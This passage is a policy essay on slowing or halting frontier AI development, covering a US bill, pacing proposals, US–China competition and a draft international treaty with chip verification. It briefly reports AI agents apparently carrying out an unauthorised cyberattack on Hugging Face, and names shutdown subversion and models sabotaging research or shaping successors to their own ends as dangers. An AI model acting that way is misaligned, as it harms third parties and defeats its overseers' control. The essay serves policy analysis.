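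The libertarian magazine Reason says in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would have companies remove dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had carried out such an attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, so a strict reading could cover models that already existed. The main definition also sets the bar at human performance, which is lower than most uses of the word "superintelligence" imply. A ban that covered existing products would give every frontier developer a reason to fight it from the start.

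Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. A more supportive Congress would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In November, Casar told *Reason* that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban has better prospects because Anthropic has itself asked for a legal limit on AI research done by AI.

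Politicians may also act in a hurry. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) thinks that both Congress and the White House could soon be willing to constrain AI progress, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a careful method by then, he expects them to use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

### Four ways to slow American companies

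In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four more detailed options. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *How to pace the US frontier* that the simplest is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the halt by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside users. Lifland and colleagues regard the halt as a stopgap until the government can let training resume under other rules.

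Another option is to set minimum shares for how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside users and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that hid valuable capability research there would then be giving it to its rivals. The government would also measure how capable models were becoming and adjust the shares.

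Alternatively, a rule could make companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends. Lifland and colleagues recommend adopting either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

Their last option is a ceiling on each company's risk, which outside assessors would estimate. They think it would be the best regime if officials ran it well, because a company could then go faster by making its work safer. But it needs more preparation, and it depends on subjective judgments that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse. Their example ceiling, a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month, is also less strict than it sounds. It adds up to about 11 per cent over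 a year, or about 38 per cent if four companies each ran an independent risk of that size.

In November two members of the project, Larsen and Dean (2026), developed the idea of limiting research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies record every job on their chips, publish how much of their computing power goes to improving capabilities, and let an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid run of AI-driven progress, by about a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and want governments to use the time to build a more durable regime.

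### How companies could game the limits

Leicht divides methods of pacing into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin with a halt and then replace it with a safety gate. The AI Futures options fit the same scheme.

| Type of pacing | What it restricts | AI Futures option | What a company gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Resources spent on improving AI | Temporary halt, or minimum shares | Relabelling research, or getting more from each chip |
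| Safety gate | Further work until a developer meets a standard | Ceiling on assessed risk | Influencing the assessor |
| Speed limit | How much progress may happen in a given time | Research only with older models | Understating how much a new model has improved |

Input limits are popular because officials can measure inputs, but Leicht thinks companies could game the limits fairly easily. A company can keep running an experiment by classifying it as product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would work even if companies reframed their activities. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The safest definition would include everything an AI company does, but that would leave the company no computing power for safety research.

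Larsen and Dean concede that their basic audit would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They think auditors with stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15 per cent could use 21 per cent, 40 per cent more than the law allows.

A cap on the share of computing power a company can use to improve capabilities also loosens as the company grows. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 64 per cent of its computing power this way. Cutting that to 15 per cent leaves it with less than a quarter of the computing power it had for this research. But if the company doubled its total computing power every year, the amount available for this research would return to its old level in just over two years. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to win the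 same political fight each time. A cap would also give American researchers an incentive to pursue methods that need fewer chips. According to Brookings, Chinese laboratories turned to such methods when American export controls left them short of chips.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety gates are vulnerable because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgments while a company with an expensive finished model pressed them to approve it. Westover expects this to lead to regulatory capture, in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Lifland also sees huge problems with letting the government block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.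 Both can be right, since regulators who approve most models may still block the most dangerous ones.

A speed limit based on a model's age avoids the dispute over whether the model is safe. But regulators would have to define which uses count as AI research and how large an improvement makes a model new, and companies would gain by arguing for narrow definitions. A limit based on a test score gives companies an incentive to worsen the score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could pass under OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit.

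Combining the rules would make evasion harder, because a company that disguised some of its research would still have to do it with old models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research computing power to an age rule, but would ideally have both, because the cap works immediately and the age rule has longer-term benefits. Leicht also wants to combine all three types, in sequence.

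### Would China catch up?

American politicians of both parties treat AI as a race with China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China through innovation instead of European-style regulation, and Senator Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling behind in AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Lobbyists used the same argument to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium on AI development. The argument is also useful to companies that dislike regulation for other reasons, which is a reason for suspicion but does not make it wrong. If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies would gain on them.

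How quickly rivals would gain on a country that slows down depends partly on how much they copy from it. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. There is some evidence for this link. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, which used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the firms, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

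These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the competitors learned. Test scores don't show this either. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. But SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks cannot separate gains due to distillation from those due to Chinese engineering. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. This is good evidence that China can do original research, but weaker evidence that it could keep up its present pace without American models.

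tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into those that come from its own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

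A simple calculation shows why this division matters. If China's speed does not change, an American lead of eight months allows a delay of only eight months, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that the Americans halve their speed, that 40 per cent of China's progress comes from copying, and that this part halves too. China then moves at 80 per cent of its former speed and needs about 27 months to catch up, and the slowdown gains more than 13. For a lead of *L* months and a copied share *s*, the delay is

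*L*/(1 − *s*).

This holds for any reduction in speed, including a complete halt. If a tenth of Chinese progress comes from copying, the delay is just under nine months, so the reply adds little. If three-quarters of it does, the delay is 32 months.

The United States could gain more by preventing the copying. In the same example, China would then move at 60 per cent of its former speed whatever the Americans did. The United States could also slow to 60 per cent and keep its lead indefinitely. Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls and for disrupting distillation, though its aim is a commanding American lead rather than a slowdown.

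The calculation assumes that copying follows American progress immediately. Chinese companies could keep learning from models already on the market for some time after a halt, so a short halt might end before it slowed them. But they would have less left to copy as they neared the frontier, so the last part of the gap could be the slowest to close.

### The size of the lead and the pace of research

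According to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, the US leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a leading Chinese one. Parrack estimates that this would make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. Slowing down might also set the US back less than it appears to, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

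Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, a company that cut the share of its computing power devoted to research from 64 to 15 per cent would roughly halve its research speed. It would then move at about nine-tenths of the Chinese laboratory's pace, so its lead would shrink slowly. This rough estimate depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China. Under a complete halt, the company's advantage in chips would not protect its lead, because the chips would do no research.

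The American lead may have grown recently. *Why Are American Large Models in the Lead Again?* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that the best American model scored 65 on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47 and ranked twelfth. Some of the apparent widening comes from a change in the tests, which the firm made harder in October. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi thinks the new tests may reveal real weaknesses in long, independent work, and suspects that recursive self-improvement is starting to pull the Americans ahead.

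*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

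Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, described AI helping to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The companies may differ, or DeepMind's position may have changed within weeks.

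In September, JS Denain of the research group Epoch AI said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026) that the companies' published data were not very strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. METR's estimate deserves more weight because it came later and used better data, but it covers one company and tasks whose results are easy to judge.

If American progress has doubled in speed and Chinese progress has not, American companies could halve their pace without losing any of their lead. But the acceleration would also make a long halt more dangerous, because a Chinese laboratory that reached the same degree of automation could pull away from the Americans just as quickly. If DeepMind's October report is closer to the truth for the industry as a whole, each month of a halt would give up less of the American lead, but there would also be less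 need for a halt yet.

### Who loses and how they could escape

How much a company loses depends on the rule. Under the minimum shares, 70 per cent of its chips would still earn money from customers. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg had already suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to serving users. Chip makers might benefit, because a company under a percentage cap can increase its research budget only by buying more chips. Investors who paid for much better models would lose more, especially under a halt. Defence agencies would have to wait for improvements while China's armed forces did not.

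Companies could threaten to leave. American allies would like to host a frontier laboratory, and in March 2026 Leicht's newsletter *Threading the Needle* published a roadmap for attracting one. But data centres are much harder to move than researchers, and the American government could restrict exports of the chips that a relocated company would need. If a pause lasted a year or two, companies would probably gain more from threatening to relocate during negotiations than from relocating.

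An exemption is easier to obtain. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions none for the armed forces, but defence officials could argue that they cannot defend the country against AI they are forbidden to build. AI companies with defence contracts would have strong reason to agree. Opponents could also work for repeal. Each impressive Chinese model would help their case. If a pause prevented accidents, voters might also doubt that it was necessary.

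A complete halt would make these problems worse the longer it lasted. Companies would keep their chips and accumulate untested ideas, and they could quickly switch the chips from serving customers back to research. Meanwhile, China would be catching up. A halt by the United States alone therefore fits the definition of a self-undermining regime, and with a lead of only a few months, it would probably not last much more than a year. It could last longer if most Chinese progress depended on copying, or if China's leaders slowed their own companies because they feared the same dangers.

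The slower options put less strain on the coalition that supports them. A percentage cap tends to weaken gradually as companies buy chips, so the companies have less need to overturn it. An age rule becomes more burdensome if progress accelerates, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the best one. A company then also gains more by secretly using the newer model. But the rule slows the research that widens this gap, which partly corrects the problem.

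### What would replace a national pause

If Congress ended a halt, the most likely replacement would be a short slowdown that begins only when AI reaches a dangerous threshold. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research into new applications or safety work. Such a rule costs companies little until it applies, so it would face less opposition than a halt, and Congress could adopt it without giving up all control. The difficulty would come when a company reached the threshold and had a valuable model to lose. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected.

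A defence exemption would become more likely if a Chinese model took the lead or if the United States and China came close to war. The exemption would move the race into government laboratories, where secrecy would keep most outside evaluators away. China could not tell whether the United States had slowed down or only hidden its work, and would probably assume the work was hidden. Such a programme could last a long time, because the agencies running it would also control most of the evidence about its dangers.

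Lifland wants to use a pause as a step towards a treaty. He would halt American AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. The plan's weakness is that a halt already gives China much of what it would want from a treaty. China has a reason to sign only if it fears the shared danger or expects the Americans to restart. A fixed end date for the pause would make a restart more believable.

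Tighter chip controls and a campaign against distillation would help the United States slow down safely, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. These measures would strengthen that suspicion. The chip controls would also give American negotiators something to offer, since China might accept limits on its own development in return for access to chips.

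## An international treaty to halt superintelligence

A halt that bound both the United States and China would answer the main objection to an American pause, because Chinese companies could not use the time to overtake American ones. The most complete plan for such a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping work on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries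 stopped. They therefore want the halt to cover every country, including those that refuse to sign the treaty.

### What the draft would ban

Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft regulates training runs by their computing power, which inspectors can measure. It bans runs above a fixed amount, requires inspectors to approve medium-sized ones, and presumes that anyone who breaks these rules is trying to build superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, and officials could exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

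The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 16 after six years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding so few. For the same reason, the draft bans designing faster AI chips and developing better ways to make them. Medical and scientific applications would stay legal as long as they did not advance general abilities.

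### Two governments in charge

The treaty would be run by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that did the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries in the treaty could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

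This arrangement would let the treaty adapt quickly but give it little formal power over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A member that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and if the Council approved it by consensus, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own territory, and apparently also a finding that they had broken the treaty. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries would still have their intelligence services. But the treaty would have to be self-enforcing between them, in Barrett's sense, since each would comply only for fear of what the other might do.

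Other countries would face much harsher treatment. The draft begins with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres where someone is trying to build superintelligence. This applies to members, countries that never joined and countries that have left. Members would agree in advance not to treat such attacks as aggression.

### Plan A, which slows development

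In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of the American pacing proposals, published a milder alternative. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly and under joint rules, and governments would check compliance. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes project member Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

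Plan A is a slowdown only compared with what its authors expect without it. In the scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo. Research would also be open. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that many companies and countries would catch up to near the frontier, so that no small group held a temporary monopoly.

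Under MIRI's halt, members would give up nearly all further progress in general-purpose AI, and this sacrifice may seem larger every year. Plan A would let members keep much of the profit, which gives them more reason to comply. But their models would also keep improving, so a country that broke away in the eighth year would start much closer to superintelligence than one that broke away in the first. Lifland would accept either deal if China agreed to it.

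### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Both plans depend on tracking AI chips. This is feasible because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and very few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

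Countries would have 120 days to find their existing chips. They would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site if necessary. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work.

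Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers to catch small clusters. Other treaty members would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

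Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so slow network cables can prevent training while still letting people use existing models. Inspectors could measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check the results. If they could not verify a chip's use, the owner would have to switch it off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive inspections. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but these sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

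To verify compliance with the research ban, governments would have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists. A few people testing a new method on ordinary computers might still escape notice.

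The draft concentrates on training and leaves people fairly free to run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that if models learned to automate research, inspectors would also need to monitor how people used them, which would be far more intrusive. METR's estimate that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research by autumn 2026 suggests that models have begun to automate it. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to cover data centres that only serve customers, along with the private data inside them.

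### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work while revealing less to them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then sign a statement such as "this model used less than the permitted amount of computing power" without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

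Under a verification-only agreement, these devices would report what the chips did, and governments would decide how to respond. Under a ruleset agreement, the devices would also block forbidden jobs. The major governments would all have to sign each new set of rules, so the one least worried about AI would in effect decide how strict they were. Each set would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would stop working without a new one. A government could therefore threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign, unless the agreement let a majority extend the old rules.

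Rivals would need to trust the devices before they could trust the statements. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own guarantee processor, and that every chip could carry both and shut down if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one tampered device.

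The hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that a version secure enough to resist covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit it to existing chips in one or two more years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, a treaty would need people inside data centres.

### Why breaking the agreement might not pay

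Petrie and colleagues argue that an agreement will hold as long as a country expects to gain less from defecting than it would lose in security when the agreement unravelled. In the model behind this claim, which also supplied the 74 per cent threshold mentioned earlier, defection pays only if

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

Here *U* is the value of winning relative to mutual compliance, *p* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, defecting is never better than complying if *p* is above 1 − 1/*U*. This threshold is 1/3 when *U* is 1.5 and 1/2 when *U* is 2. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*U*, but that follows from their inequality only when *U* is 2. When *U* is 1.5, the correct threshold is half the one they give, so agreements would be stable more often than they suggest.

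They also point out a weakness that works in the other direction. The model treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, but a country with a very large lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. It would then face less risk than two countries in a close race. A government that expected to gain such a lead could therefore fear a race in general and still think its own defection was fairly safe.

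Verification-only and ruleset agreements differ mainly in *q*, the first defector's chance of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Under a verification-only agreement, the other side would quickly notice a forbidden training run and could start its own, because its chips would not prevent it. If *q* were only 55 per cent, defection would be worth 0.74, less than compliance. Under a ruleset agreement, a country that secretly evaded the rules would face a rival whose chips still enforced them. If that raised *q* to 85 per cent, defection would be worth 1.15.

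A side hoping to exploit a flaw in the hardware would have to find it first, and might be caught searching. If discovery ended the agreement and left both sides in an even race worth 0.68, the search would be worthwhile only if success were more than about twice as likely as discovery. These chances are illustrative, but they show why a ruleset agreement needs both good hardware and good intelligence about attempts to break it.

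Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a technology let a country win, or do catastrophic damage, before its rival could react. Under nearly continuous monitoring, the country would have to do this within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. This is still hard to imagine, but it becomes less so as AI speeds up research, which makes rules that physically delay a breakout more valuable. A verification-only agreement would also leave huge numbers of unlocked chips ready for use, so if it collapsed, the race that followed would be extremely fast.

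### How a halt would end

Most proposals for a halt cover how to start it in much more detail than how to end it. Finke examined the exit terms of eight treaties and treaty systems, including those on naval arms, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none specified a goal that would end the treaty once met. The terms mainly set rules for members that want to leave early.

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are sensible, but companies waiting to restart would have every reason to fund optimistic experts, and a government that benefited from the halt could always find the evidence insufficient.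 Finke sees a general trade-off between a fixed date, which is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and progress in safety research, which is the right thing to measure but hard to measure without dispute.

Finke's own proposal is a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country that wanted to race could therefore refuse every proposal and wait. Under MIRI's terms, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place for ever by vetoing any change, and the other could escape them only by leaving the treaty. Finke acknowledges that a known end date also gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and ideas to use when the limit ends.

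A country could leave the MIRI treaty on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It seems unlikely that the United States or China would do this merely because it had promised to. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as installing switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or placing the clusters in third countries that could seize them.

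Finke prefers four months' notice because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. Members could then leave before an outsider with newly acquired chips overtook them. The shorter period makes sense only if outsiders can get the chips. If MIRI's export controls worked, members would not need a quick exit, and a long notice period would protect those that stayed.

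### The leader's lead

A common limit, like the capability ceiling that OpenAI proposed, would hold back the leader first. In the model above, with winning worth 1.5, a leader that thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, that threshold would rise to 26 per cent. If the leader had an 80 per cent chance and saw a risk of only 10 per cent, the follower could still persuade it to sign by offering concessions that made the agreement worth 8 per cent more to the leader than an equal balance of power. China might offer more intrusive inspections or accept continued American control over the supply of chips.

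Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months. A smaller lead makes signing easier, because the leader has less to give up. It also makes cheating more dangerous, since a few months of secret work could put either side ahead. The best time to negotiate may therefore be when the two sides are close, but that is also when they most need reliable inspections.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no amount of verification will settle this. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. This is a strong objection to any particular set of terms, but it doesn't show that no acceptable terms exist. If both governments feared catastrophe enough, each would accept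 a worse bargain than it would today, and they could then find terms they both accept.

### States that stay out

A country outside the treaty could build superintelligence itself, or attract researchers and companies that wanted to escape the rules. MIRI adds that members would have to pay to monitor such a country even if it did neither. Companies in member countries would lose business to competitors outside the treaty and lobby their governments to leave, while companies in other countries would lobby against joining.

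MIRI replies that a coalition that controls chips, the factories that make them and remote access to them can contain everyone else. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors there would see what they ran. The chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban AI services from outside the treaty and forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere. A country that joined would get supervised access to chips, and poorer members would get help with the costs.

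This reply is convincing as long as China joins the treaty. The coalition would then contain nearly everyone able to build advanced chips, and an outsider would need many years to build its own supply chain. Without China, the coalition would face a rival that already makes some notable AI chips. The reply also depends on the research ban working. If researchers somewhere kept finding ways to train models with less compute, the old chips outside the treaty would become more useful even as they wore out.

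MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden technology. Neither example is very reassuring, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions that badly hurt it, and Iran's programme survived years of repeated sabotage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive a few failures, but Scher and colleagues hold that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so their treaty would need to work better than the one it is modelled on.

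The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent. Its members agreed to stop buying ozone-depleting chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop selling to them. As more countries joined, each outsider lost more of its trade. The threat of trade restrictions was credible partly because the members' own chemical companies gained from keeping out cheap imports. Members also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and in 1990 created a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

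MIRI's proposed import ban on AI services would work much the same way, because it would protect companies that obeyed the rules. The export ban on chips would be harder to maintain, since the members' chip makers would lose customers. The larger difference is that a government that expected superintelligence to give it military dominance would have no substitute for it if it joined, whereas manufacturers could sell refrigerators that used other chemicals. The Protocol could also work despite some cheating. Factories in eastern China illegally made a banned chemical for several years in the 2010s without stopping the ozone layer's recovery.

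### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have so far agreed only on measures that require them to give up little. In 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed on an incident hotline. The hotline could help in an accident. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, American officials would have needed a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline does not limit either country's AI development or let either side verify how many chips the other has.

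Scher and colleagues describe a possible path from contacts like these to a full treaty. The governments would first make joint promises, such as not using AI to start attacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres each year and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing inspections together. A hotline fits the second stage, but checking a later treaty would depend on the lists and warnings. MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss. That is true of some treaties, but a crisis could just as easily lead the two countries to blame each other.

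### What each state would lose

Under the treaty, the United States would lose its lead in AI, and its companies would lose most of the growth their investors have paid for. It could avoid this most easily by not signing. If it did sign, it could withdraw under a new president, and its companies would campaign for withdrawal from the first day.

China would gain from the treaty because its companies would no longer be behind in any way that mattered for frontier training, but its chip industry would suffer. The draft bans research on better AI chips and lets the United States veto sales of chip-making equipment, so China would be stuck with inferior factories for as long as the halt lasted. The Chinese government has spent heavily on becoming independent of foreign chips, so it would find this hard to accept and would have a motive to continue chip development in secret.

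Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose customers outside the treaty, and the Council could limit how many AI chips their factories made. They would have no vote unless the two great powers gave them one, although the treaty could not work without them. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material. These countries would be more likely to bargain for a seat or compensation than to break away, since none of them can make advanced chips alone. Smuggling would be a growing problem, however, because outsiders would pay more as chips became scarcer outside the treaty. The British rubber scheme similarly rewarded growers who had never joined.

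Countries outside the treaty would be held in a permanently inferior position by the threat of attack. Most would probably join, because they could not build frontier AI anyway and would want access to chips. The choice would be harder for a large state such as Russia or India. Its chances of racing successfully to superintelligence would fall as its hardware aged, unless some research continued despite the ban.

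The treaty would therefore tend to get stronger against outsiders and weaker between its two founders. MIRI's draft allows factories to keep making chips, and every new data centre would shorten the time either founder needed to break out. The Council could prevent this by limiting production, but only if both countries agreed. With a firm limit on chips, frequent inspections and a shared fear of catastrophe, the halt could last for many years. Without the limit, the treaty would count as self-undermining even if both countries signed in good faith. It would also undermine itself if the research ban failed, because training that needed less computing power would have the same effect as more chips.

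### What would follow a halt

A verified speed limit is the best replacement for the halt, and the easiest to reach if the halt ends by agreement. Governments could raise the training limit in steps, as Finke proposes, and the registers and inspectors would already be in place. Companies and their investors would have less reason to fight the rules once the companies could sell better models again. But the limit would have to hold even when both sides wanted to raise it. As models improved, governments would also have less time to respond to a breakout, so inspections would need to get faster with each increase.

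Narrow bans would be easier to keep but would achieve less. The two countries could promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons or attack hospitals, and both would probably keep the promise because neither wants those things to happen. Such bans could last for decades, like the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, while the AI race continued. A ban on letting AI build its own successors would address the danger more directly, but it would be much harder to verify because the work happens inside ordinary data centres and looks a lot like other software development.

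If the halt ended because one country caught the other cheating, both would likely start racing again. Each would have a large stock of idle chips and years of untested ideas, and would assume that the other had a head start. Within weeks, they could have more capable AI than when the halt began. The danger might frighten both governments back into talks, but much stronger models would already be running, and each government would know that the other had broken out of an agreement before.

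## Caps on computing power

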